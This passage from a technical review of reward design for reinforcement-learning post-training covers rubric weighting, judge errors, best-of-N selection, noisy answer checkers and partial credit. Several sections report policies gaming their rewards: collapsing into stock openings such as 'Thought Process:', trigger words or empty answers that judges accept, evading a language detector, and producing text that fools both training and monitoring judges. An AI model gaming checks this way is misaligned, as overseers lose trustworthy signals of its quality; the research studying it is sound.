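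On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Language-model judges often favour longer answers, which makes their preference for the shorter ones here more notable. But the panel's ratings aren't ground truth, and asking it to rate conciseness may have made length weigh more in those ratings.

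The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90.2% of the weight was on criteria for what a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose by 14.9 points, while the share of the second kind fell by 2.0. After weighting, these changes added about 13.4 points to the reward and subtracted less than 0.2, so the policy could become less accurate with almost no loss of reward.

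A rubric's writer can add penalties, but listing the facts an answer needs is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. A rubric's quality also depends on the information its writer has. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubric writers had one.

### Right answers with wrong steps

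Solutions to mathematics problems often reach the right answer despite a mistake. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and had each step judged separately. Half of the 388 solutions with a right answer contained at least one wrong step, and 350 of their 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. Some of the wrong steps may be slips that the solution later corrects.

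GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces wrong steps in high-scoring responses and penalises right steps in low-scoring ones. Combining rubric scores into one score for the whole response doesn't solve this. It can also encourage displays of effort, because if the rubric credits self-correction, the policy can learn to keep correcting itself. After training with such rewards, the policy repeatedly rewrote and rechecked its steps in 48.1% of responses to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, often without finishing.

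Xie and colleagues instead have a judge attach each rubric item to a particular step. Items reward good practice, penalise known mistakes or give a bonus for unusual insight. Let d be the total credit for step k of a response, and let r be the reward for the final answer and its format. Leaving out the small constants that prevent division by zero, the advantage of every token in that step is

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}+\frac{d-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

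Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of r across the group, and μₖ and σₖ are those of the credit for step k. In a correct solution with a wrong third step, the first term still reinforces the whole solution, but the second term can reduce or reverse the update for that step.

This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.57 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.75 points for Qwen3-32B, compared with ordinary rubric rewards. On AIME 2025, the share of responses with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, and the share that looped fell to 26.5%.

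One weakness is that the method compares steps by number, although the third step of one solution may serve a different purpose from the third step of another. More than a quarter of the responses still looped, although Xie and colleagues say that separating the two terms removes the incentive to loop. A step with undeserved rubric credit still gets a higher advantage through the second term.

### Compute, consistency and persuasion

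Written judgments take far more time and computation than scores. Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 judgments. Jiao and colleagues measured 9.5 seconds per judgment for their smaller model, so the 28 would take almost four and a half minutes if run one after another. Their fastest scalar model could score all eight responses in about a tenth of a second. Jiao and colleagues point out that a training system can judge responses while the policy continues to work, which reduces the waiting time but not the computation.

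The judge in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) saves computation by writing out its reasoning only when its internal uncertainty is high. The 32-billion-parameter version averages 79.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 85.9% for the 14-billion-parameter branch-and-rethink model. Such a judge will skip the reasoning when it is confidently wrong, and Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that judges are often confidently wrong about factual errors and broken constraints.

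Generative judges can also be inconsistent. One that compares pairs may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and random sampling can change its verdict from one run to the next. A scalar model avoids both problems because it gives each response to a prompt one fixed score.

Taking several verdicts reduces random variation but not errors that the judges share. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so the study's result implies an average correlation of about 0.44.

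Judges can also mark a response correct when it has no content. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the whole response was a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". Although the judges had a reference answer, Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of these responses as correct, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. In another study they review, simple patterns fooled generative answer checkers in up to 77.9% of cases, while checkers that output only a verdict resisted them.

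Reasoning judges can be harder to exploit, but policies trained with them may learn to write text that other judges overrate too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy trained with a reasoning judge also got inflated scores from the stronger judge used for evaluation, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. This limits a common way of detecting exploitation, which is to compare the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, does this every 20 steps and treats a growing gap as the warning sign. If both judges overrate the policy's text, their scores rise together and the gap doesn't grow.

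## What ranking errors do to selection and training

Best-of-N returns only the response that the judge ranks first, so it can turn a rare flaw into a common one. Suppose that 10% of a policy's responses contain a particular flaw, such as a false statement in a polished answer, and that the judge always scores a response with the flaw above one without it. A single response has the flaw 10% of the time. When the policy writes N responses, the system returns a flawed one whenever at least one of the N has the flaw. If f is the share of responses with the flaw, the probability of this is

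$$1-(1-f)^N$$

For f = 0.1 and N = 16, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

| Share of responses with the flaw | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |

A judge whose errors are unrelated to the content does far less damage. If it scored responses at random, the system would return a flawed one 10% of the time for any N, the same rate as if the policy had written only one response.

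The two kinds of error can produce the same accuracy figure. Suppose a judge always ranks flawed responses above unflawed ones on half of the prompts and below them on the other half. Given one response of each kind, it picks the unflawed one 50% of the time, as the random judge does. But when it picks the best of 16 responses, its choice has the flaw 81% of the time on the first half of the prompts and practically never on the other half. That is about 41% overall, four times the random judge's share.

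Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a judge that ranks every pair correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N, whatever the size of its score differences. With an imperfect judge, the errors that matter are at the very top of the ranking. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy selection can reach depends on how the judge performs at thresholds so strict that it accepts almost no wrong responses. Tests with few samples can't predict that accuracy, so a judge that works well at N = 4 may fail at N = 64.

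### Benchmark scores and best-of-16

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in a best-of-16 experiment. They used one 8-billion-parameter Tulu policy to generate all the responses. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests, so the scores account for about three quarters of the variation in those averages.

The 113 reward models had a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation is good evidence that a reward model scoring 75 will select better responses than one scoring 50, but weak evidence about two models that are a point apart. A score in a related domain can be more useful than the average. Math scores predicted selection in mathematics and programming especially well, while Focus and Ties scores predicted less, probably because none of the seven tests directly measures those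 abilities.

### Eight correct answers, four of them rejected

Training changes the policy, so an error in one round of scoring affects the responses in the next. Suppose a policy in GRPO training writes eight responses to the cycling question, all with the right value. Four end in 35% and four in 0.35, but the answer checker accepts only 35%. The rewards are four ones and four zeros, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each accepted response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5, or +1, and each rejected response has an advantage of −1.

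The arithmetic is equally good in all eight responses, so this update can't improve it. The two sets differ consistently only in the form of the answer, and the update makes answers written as "35%" more likely and answers written as "0.35" less likely.

If all eight responses end in 0.35, every reward is zero, even though the answers are correct. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are also zero, so the formula for the advantage divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set every advantage to zero in this case. The group therefore produces no update from the reward, just as if all eight answers had been wrong.

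The next table adds two other groups, one of which includes the wrong answer 40%.

| Group of eight responses | Advantage of 35% | Advantage of 0.35 | Advantage of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 35%, four 0.35 | +1 | −1 | |
| One 35%, seven 0.35 | +2.65 | −0.38 | |
| Two 35%, four 0.35, two 40% | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Eight 0.35 | | 0 | |

In the third group, the correct answer 0.35 gets the same penalty as the wrong answer 40%. In the second group, the only response in the accepted form gets a large advantage, so that form can spread quickly once the policy starts to write it. If the policy writes a percentage in 5% of responses, about a third of groups contain at least one. But if it does so in only 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred does, and training on such questions mostly produces no update.

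If the question demands a percentage, the policy should learn to write one. A developer may also want this if another program reads the answers and can only handle percentages. If the question leaves the form open, the preference for percentages is arbitrary. It does little harm on that question, but a policy trained on many references written as percentages may learn to write them even when a user asks for a decimal.

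### Random errors

If the checker had instead rejected four of the eight responses at random, the advantages would still be +1 and −1, but they would go to different forms in different groups. Over many groups, the updates for and against each form would roughly cancel out.

If ρ₀ is the false-positive rate and ρ₁ the false-negative rate, the strength of the signal that remains under random errors is the denominator of Cai and colleagues' backward correction:

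$$J = 1-\rho_0-\rho_1$$

J is the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect responses, and a perfect checker has a J of 1. A theoretical analysis reviewed by Gupta and Joshi predicts that the policy improves more slowly when J is between 0 and 1, drifts when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative. Results on programming problems matched these predictions, except that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. At J = 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. With error-free rewards, it scored 20.8.

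Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. In another study in the review, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 test with the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, which J alone doesn't predict.

The harm also depends on whether the errors affect whole groups or single responses. Reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than two points in one experiment, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by between 3.0 and 4.7. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If all eight responses in a group are correct, reversing all the rewards leaves them equal, so there is still no update. Reversing only one gives that response an advantage of −2.65, which strongly pushes the model away from a correct answer.

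Random errors can also damage abilities outside the training subject. Gupta and Joshi report that in Cai and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training on uncorrected noisy rewards.

An improved test score doesn't prove that the rewards were informative. One team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and still raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test during its original training, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from their first 60%, while Llama could reconstruct only 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the result matters beyond this experiment because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model.

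### Errors that a policy can avoid or trigger

A systematic error depends on a property of the response, so the policy can learn to avoid that property or to produce more of it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact checker exists. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO and added one kind of error to the checker at a time. They set the difficulty so that training with an exact checker would raise accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

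| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reverses verdicts at random | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls |
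| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

The LaTeX bracket is the closest match to the rejected 0.35. The policy first stopped using the bracket, then learned the arithmetic from rewards that were now correct. Even the rule against English, which at first rejected nearly every correct answer, only delayed learning. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its text. These policies improved because they could find a form that the checker accepted. If a checker rejects every answer to a class of questions, no such form exists and training on those questions can't help.

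False positives had a different effect because they rewarded wrong answers. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, so the groups produced almost no updates and learning stalled.

Egashira and colleagues then made the checker accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided tolerance teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate. A checker with a lower error rate before training can therefore be a worse choice for training.

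The two trigger words had different effects because the policy changed its answers more to use "python" than to use "Certainly". It opened with "Certainly" and then mostly worked through the sum correctly, but to use "python" it wrote something resembling a program and then gave an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 85.6% with a correct checker, but ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" as the trigger and 0.6% with "python".

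The team measured this difference with a quantity called conditional advantage. If S is the set of responses that contain a trigger t, and A* is the advantage that a perfect checker would give a response, then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}A^*(y)$$

Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so each correct response has a true advantage of +1 and each incorrect one has −1. If the trigger occurs in three correct responses and one incorrect one, C is (3 − 1)/4, or +0.5, and if those counts are reversed, C is −0.5.

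In further tests with three-token triggers, triggers that were common at the start usually led to a stall when C was positive and a collapse when it was negative. Rare triggers tended to disappear before causing harm when C was negative, but could still spread when C was positive because they increased along with correct responses.

A grading rule that accepts 0.35% when the answer is 35% produces false positives, but a policy can gain little by exploiting them. The policy has to do the same division to reach either answer, and both earn the same reward. The rule therefore doesn't push the policy toward writing 0.35%, but it can't correct a policy that already does. Accepting any answer with a percent sign would be much more dangerous, because the policy could earn the reward without doing the division.

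In these experiments, using a perfect checker on one step in ten turned most stalls into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct working.

The experiments used artificial errors, small models and one kind of sum, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar outcomes with real judges. In one case, a language-model judge tended to accept stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten mathematics training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. By contrast, a set of incomplete program tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit them.

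### Training with learned reward models

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of reinforcement learning. They used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu policy with PPO, then averaged each trained policy's scores on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data as the team's reward models averaged 60.3.

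Reward models that scored poorly on the benchmark produced weaker policies, but the gains from higher scores soon levelled off. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse than this because either the model they were built on or the prompts they were trained on didn't match the policy's training. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Ai2's Tulu 3 8B come from the same base model, but their later training differs. Reward models built on Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, and a smaller penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't help. Results also fell when the team trained the reward model only on Skywork's data and then ran PPO on Tulu prompts.

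Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the method behind a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model and data, rather than download the finished reward model. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2. For each policy, they reported the best version saved during training across several settings. This is a fair way to measure what a reward model can achieve, but it hides any decline later in training.

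### Accuracy and the spread of scores

Razin and colleagues explain why a judge can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose the policy answers the cycling question with 35% half the time and 40% the other half. One judge scores these answers 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both have perfect accuracy. But if p is the probability of the right answer, the basic policy-gradient update to its log-odds is proportional to

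$$p(1-p)\,\bigl(r_{\text{right}}-r_{\text{wrong}}\bigr)$$

This is 0.005 for the first judge and 0.2 for the second, so the second starts to teach the policy 40 times faster.

A larger learning rate would solve the problem if the scores were equally compressed on every prompt, but often they aren't. A reward model might separate gibberish from sensible text by a wide margin but give all sensible responses nearly the same score. The wide margin doesn't help train a policy that never writes gibberish. On another prompt, the same reward model might give the likely responses widely different scores, and the larger learning rate would then make the updates too big.

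Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores over responses sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed for the expected true reward to rise by a given amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the average variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the judge is.

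They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models to imitate ArmoRM, varying how many of the training comparisons used the policy's own responses and how many came from an existing dataset. They also made a compressed copy of ArmoRM, which ranked responses in the same order but with smaller differences between their scores. The table shows three of the five reward models, along with the compressed copy and the true reward.

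| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed copy of the true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

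The compressed copy raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imitations worked better than the true reward. But over longer training, the gains from the imitations levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy and 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accurate judges are harmful, since there were only six reward models and the team had deliberately compressed the most accurate one.

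In another experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest score on the original RewardBench, 65.4, but the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained on it made the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but their true reward didn't rise to match. Which of the four worked best also varied by policy, because reward variance depends on the responses a policy tends to write.

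GRPO's rescaling within each group removes part of the problem, since the two judges' scores in the cycling example would produce the same advantages. But it also magnifies tiny score differences between equally good responses, and these may have more to do with wording than quality.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that accuracy is a poor predictor of training results. The team used 13 reward models to train each of four policies with up to 3 billion parameters. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative. An adjusted measure that ignores some harmless errors usually had a higher correlation, but still below 0.4. The trends were similar with RewardBench 2 accuracy and with a GPT model judging the trained policies. This is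 less encouraging than Malik and colleagues' result, but both experiments suggest that benchmark accuracy is more useful for rejecting bad reward models than for choosing between good ones.

### Over-optimisation

Training a policy against an imperfect reward model for long enough can make the policy worse while its scores keep rising, an effect researchers call over-optimisation. The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022), which used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. Later experiments have often copied this design.

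*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model learns from one distribution of responses, while policy training shifts the policy towards another. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the first distribution therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on the second. Training also moves the policy towards responses the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates.

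With best-of-N, the chance of returning a particular response is at most N times the chance that the policy writes it in a single attempt. If the policy writes a phrase that the reward model overrates in one of every million responses, best-of-16 returns it in at most 16 of every million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update can make the phrase more common in the next round.

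*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives an example of the difference between selection and training. The team trained reward models in several ways, used them with a small Llama policy, and scored the results with a larger gold reward model. Three performed about equally well in best-of-N selection. In PPO, two of the three soon led to worse policies because the policy had learned to exploit their errors, a problem the best-of-N comparison did not reveal.

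A reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses can give an earlier warning of over-optimisation. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the reward models that tended to cause over-optimisation were accurate on the dataset's responses but less accurate on the policy's. This accuracy has to be measured throughout training, because a judge could become less reliable as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, which didn't involve training, where a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

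A policy can learn to exploit surface style. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained with GRPO on the scores of a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when the researchers rephrased its responses, so that part of the gain depended on wording. In another experiment, a process reward model judged whole solutions, and the policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31%.

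## Designing a reward that combines quality, correctness and form

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, so a developer who uses a reward model, an answer checker and a program that tests the form has to combine their results.

Suppose the cycling question ends with "Give your answer as a percentage". Let v be 1 if the value is right and 0 otherwise, let f be 1 if the form is right and 0 otherwise, and let q be the reward model's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The value check should accept 35%, 0.35 and 7/20 and reject 0.35%, while the form check only looks for a percent sign. If the value check also rejected 0.35 because of its notation, the combined reward would penalize a formatting mistake as if it were an arithmetic error.

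### A sum, a gate and reduced credit

A weighted sum adds the three results, for example

$$R_{\text{sum}} = 0.4\,v + 0.2\,f + 0.4\,q$$

A gate gives no reward at all unless value and form both pass, and only then lets quality count:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = v f\,\frac{1+q}{2}$$

Reduced credit adds a small fixed reward for a right value in the wrong form:

$$R_{\text{reduced}} = v f\,\frac{1+q}{2} + 0.3\,v(1-f)$$

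The table applies the formulas to four responses. The weights and quality scores are made up.

| Response | v | f | q | Sum | Gate | Reduced credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ends in 35% | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Polished, ends in 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Polished, ends in 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, ends in 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

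Under the sum, the polished response that ignores the instruction scores higher than the short one that follows it, because it gains 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, for its extra polish and loses only 0.2 for the broken constraint. Different weights can prevent this. If the weight on form exceeds the weight on quality, polish can't make up for a broken constraint. If the weight on value exceeds the other two combined, a wrong answer can't outscore a right one. Weights of 0.6 for value, 0.25 for form and 0.15 for quality meet both conditions, and they give the short response 0.90 and the polished one 0.74.

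These guarantees depend on q staying between 0 and 1, so they don't hold if a developer adds a scalar reward model's raw scores.

The gate needs no such balancing, but it makes the checkers' errors more damaging. If the value check wrongly rejects a correct response, the response gets no reward, however good its form and quality are. Under the sum, it would still get some reward for both.

Reduced credit keeps responses in the right order as long as the fixed reward is below 0.5, the lowest reward a fully compliant response can earn. It suits cases where a decimal is still of some use to the reader. If the answer goes to a program that can handle only percentages, a decimal is useless and the gate suits the task better.

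### When a gate leaves a policy without a signal

Suppose a policy divides correctly half the time and, independently, writes a percentage in 1% of its responses. Then 0.5% of its responses pass the gate, and about 4% of groups of eight contain a pass. In the other 96%, every reward is zero, so GRPO makes no update.

With reduced credit for correct decimals, nearly every group contains both right and wrong values, so the policy can learn the division. Once it divides correctly every time, about 8% of groups contain a percentage with the right value, twice as many as before. But most groups consist of eight correct decimals that all earn 0.3, so these groups produce no update either.

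In practice, training can also go through long stretches without a signal. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. In about 70% of the steps, all the responses were wrong and the update was zero. Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48.

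A developer can estimate how often a strict reward would have no successes to reinforce by sampling many responses per prompt. *VerIF* (2025) sampled 64 responses per prompt from two models on IFEval. The share of prompts with at least one fully compliant response was more than 20% higher than the share solved with a single response. A strict reward therefore had some successes to reinforce on prompts where one attempt usually failed, although many training runs generate fewer than 64 responses per prompt.

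### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reduced credit seems fairer than a gate, since 0.35 is a better answer than 40%. But a reward that accurately reflects each response's quality doesn't always train a model fastest. In their April 2026 paper on imperfect rewards, Shang and colleagues compare the proxy reward used in training with the true reward the developer cares about. They call any difference between the two an error and sort errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

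| Kind of error | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: a bad response scores above the best one | The policy learns the bad response | 40% scores above 35% |
| Harmful: a bad but likely response gets a middling score | The policy can stall on it | 40% scores below 35% but above the policy's average |
| Benign: a wrong score is still below the policy's average | Usually little effect | Nonsense gets 0.1 instead of 0 when the average is 0.4 |
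| Benign: a wrong score goes to a very unlikely response | Little effect | The policy almost never writes the response |
| Beneficial: a mediocre but likely response gets a low score | The policy can reach the best response sooner | 0.35 gets 0 when the policy seldom writes 35% |

The reasoning starts from the policy's logits, the numbers from which it computes the probability of each response. In the simplest case, where training on one response doesn't directly affect the logit of another, the logit of response y changes at the rate

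$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-V\bigr)$$

Here π(y) is the probability of the response, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. A response with a below-average reward becomes less likely, so its exact score matters little. The score does matter if the response is actually the best one, because a correct answer with a wrongly low score will not become more likely. A very unlikely response has little effect because π(y) is close to zero.

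The formula also explains how a mediocre response can slow down learning. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best response starts with a probability of 5% and has a reward of 1, while a mediocre one starts at 50% and has a reward of 0.8. Three bad responses share the other 45%, and each has a reward of −1. The average reward is 0, so the mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the best response's at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Because the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast, the best response's probability falls at first.

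If the mediocre response also gets −1, the average falls to −0.9. The mediocre response's logit now falls at a rate of 0.05 while the best response's logit rises at 0.095, so the best response becomes more likely from the start. The policy learns faster even though the mediocre response's score is wrong.

With the accurate reward, the policy eventually produces the mediocre response almost every time. Its average reward is then close to 0.8, and the best response is so rare that its logit barely moves. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out unlikely enough.

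The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact updates, and a mediocre response doesn't always stop the policy from learning the best one. If the policy represents the two responses in similar ways, making the mediocre one more likely can also make the best one more likely, but if it represents them in opposed ways, it may never reach the best one. A solution ending in 0.35 shares nearly all its working with one ending in 35%, which is a reason to expect reduced credit to do less harm here, though nobody has tested this for answer form.

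The result for unlikely responses is also limited to a fixed amount of training. The longer the training, the rarer a response has to be for the result to hold, so an overrated phrase that has no effect in a short run can still spread in a long one.

### Half a reward for each constraint

Shang and colleagues then tested partial credit on a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off. They took 4,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection and added the same two IFBench constraints to each, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained the model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 96 responses per prompt. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

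When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while full-compliance rewards could teach it both. When it initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work. The patterns were similar with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

The stricter reward is not reliably better. In the main example, the model learned both constraints in only about half the runs with this reward and neither in the rest. The outcome depended on whether the model produced enough fully compliant responses early on, and it varied even with the same random seed. With some other pairs of constraints, the model learned both under partial credit despite a large initial difference, and the stricter reward sometimes failed on those pairs. It often failed when the model almost never met both constraints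 at the start. The team picked pairs that illustrated each kind of behaviour, so the results don't show how common each one is.

A developer can start with partial credit and later switch to rewarding only full compliance. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this order beat using the strict reward throughout when fully correct responses were almost absent at the start. For the cycling question, the developer would give 0.3 for a correct decimal until the policy regularly writes some percentages, then lower that credit to zero.

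Partial credit also gives a policy more ways to exploit the reward. Verma rewarded a search agent for word overlap between its answer and the reference. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. An answer can share words with the reference and still be wrong, whereas a response that meets one of two constraints has made real progress.

### Training on constraint checks

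In most real training sets, the constraints differ from prompt to prompt. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on some constraints helps with others. They wrote 29 new kinds of constraint with checking functions and added the 25 kinds from IFEval. None of these overlap with the 58 in IFBench. They attached up to six constraints to each training prompt and trained with GRPO, adding up the rewards for the constraints each response met.

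The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model already trained with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 measures general response quality with a language model as the judge.

| Test | Before | After training on constraints |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (unseen constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
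| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The 19-point gain on IFBench can't come from learning those particular rules. The score rose most on constraints about words, such as which ones to use, going from 7.0 to 48.1, and rose by only about eight points on counting constraints. Training on several constraints at once helped, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. The trained model still failed more than half of the benchmark.

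This reward gives partial credit, as did the reward in the runs where Qwen3-1.7B learned only the easier constraint, yet it produced a large improvement. Shang and colleagues repeated the same pair of constraints on every prompt, while Pyatkin and colleagues varied them, so a policy couldn't earn much reward by mastering one easy rule. This difference suggests that varying the constraints reduces the risk of stalling, but neither team tested this directly.

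The loss on AlpacaEval 2 came from the trained model neglecting the user's request. When GPT-4.1 judged responses against the prompts with the constraints removed, it scored the original model higher. In an extreme example, a user asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords, six highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model printed the keywords in bold over and over and didn't solve the problem.

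Pyatkin and colleagues therefore added a learned reward model. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. Because the reward uses a threshold instead of adding the raw score, an extremely polished response gets no more for quality than one that scores just above 7. A response that meets no constraint gets nothing for quality.

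The model trained this way scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, so it avoided most of the loss. But it scored only 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench, which tests unseen constraints and where it kept less than a quarter of the original gain. The team describes instruction following as slightly lower, which fits IFEval better than IFBench. The run also used 8 responses per prompt instead of the usual 16 and stopped after 1,100 steps, which may partly explain the lower instruction-following scores.

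When a prompt has several constraints, the formula can still let quality outweigh a constraint. Suppose each constraint met adds 1 to V. A response that meets one of three constraints and has a quality score above 7 earns 2, while one that meets two and scores below 7 earns only 1.5. Counting quality only when a response meets every constraint would prevent this, but fewer responses from a weak policy would then qualify.

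### Paying for format separately

Developers often add a small reward for following a format, such as putting the answer in a box, so that a policy has something to learn before it can solve the problem. In a July 2026 handbook, Verma warns that the format reward can reach its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. He says practitioners often complain about this, even when the format reward is much smaller than the reward for a correct answer.

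Giving the format reward a small weight may not help under GRPO, because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group. If nothing else varies within the group, the size of the format reward makes no difference. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a percent sign earns 0.1. In a group of eight wrong answers, four have the sign and earn 0.1, and four earn nothing. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the percent sign earned 10 points.

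The weight matters once a group contains a right answer. Suppose one response is right and has the sign, three are wrong with the sign, and four are wrong without it. Their advantages are +2.62, −0.21 and −0.50 respectively, so the update mostly reinforces the right answer.

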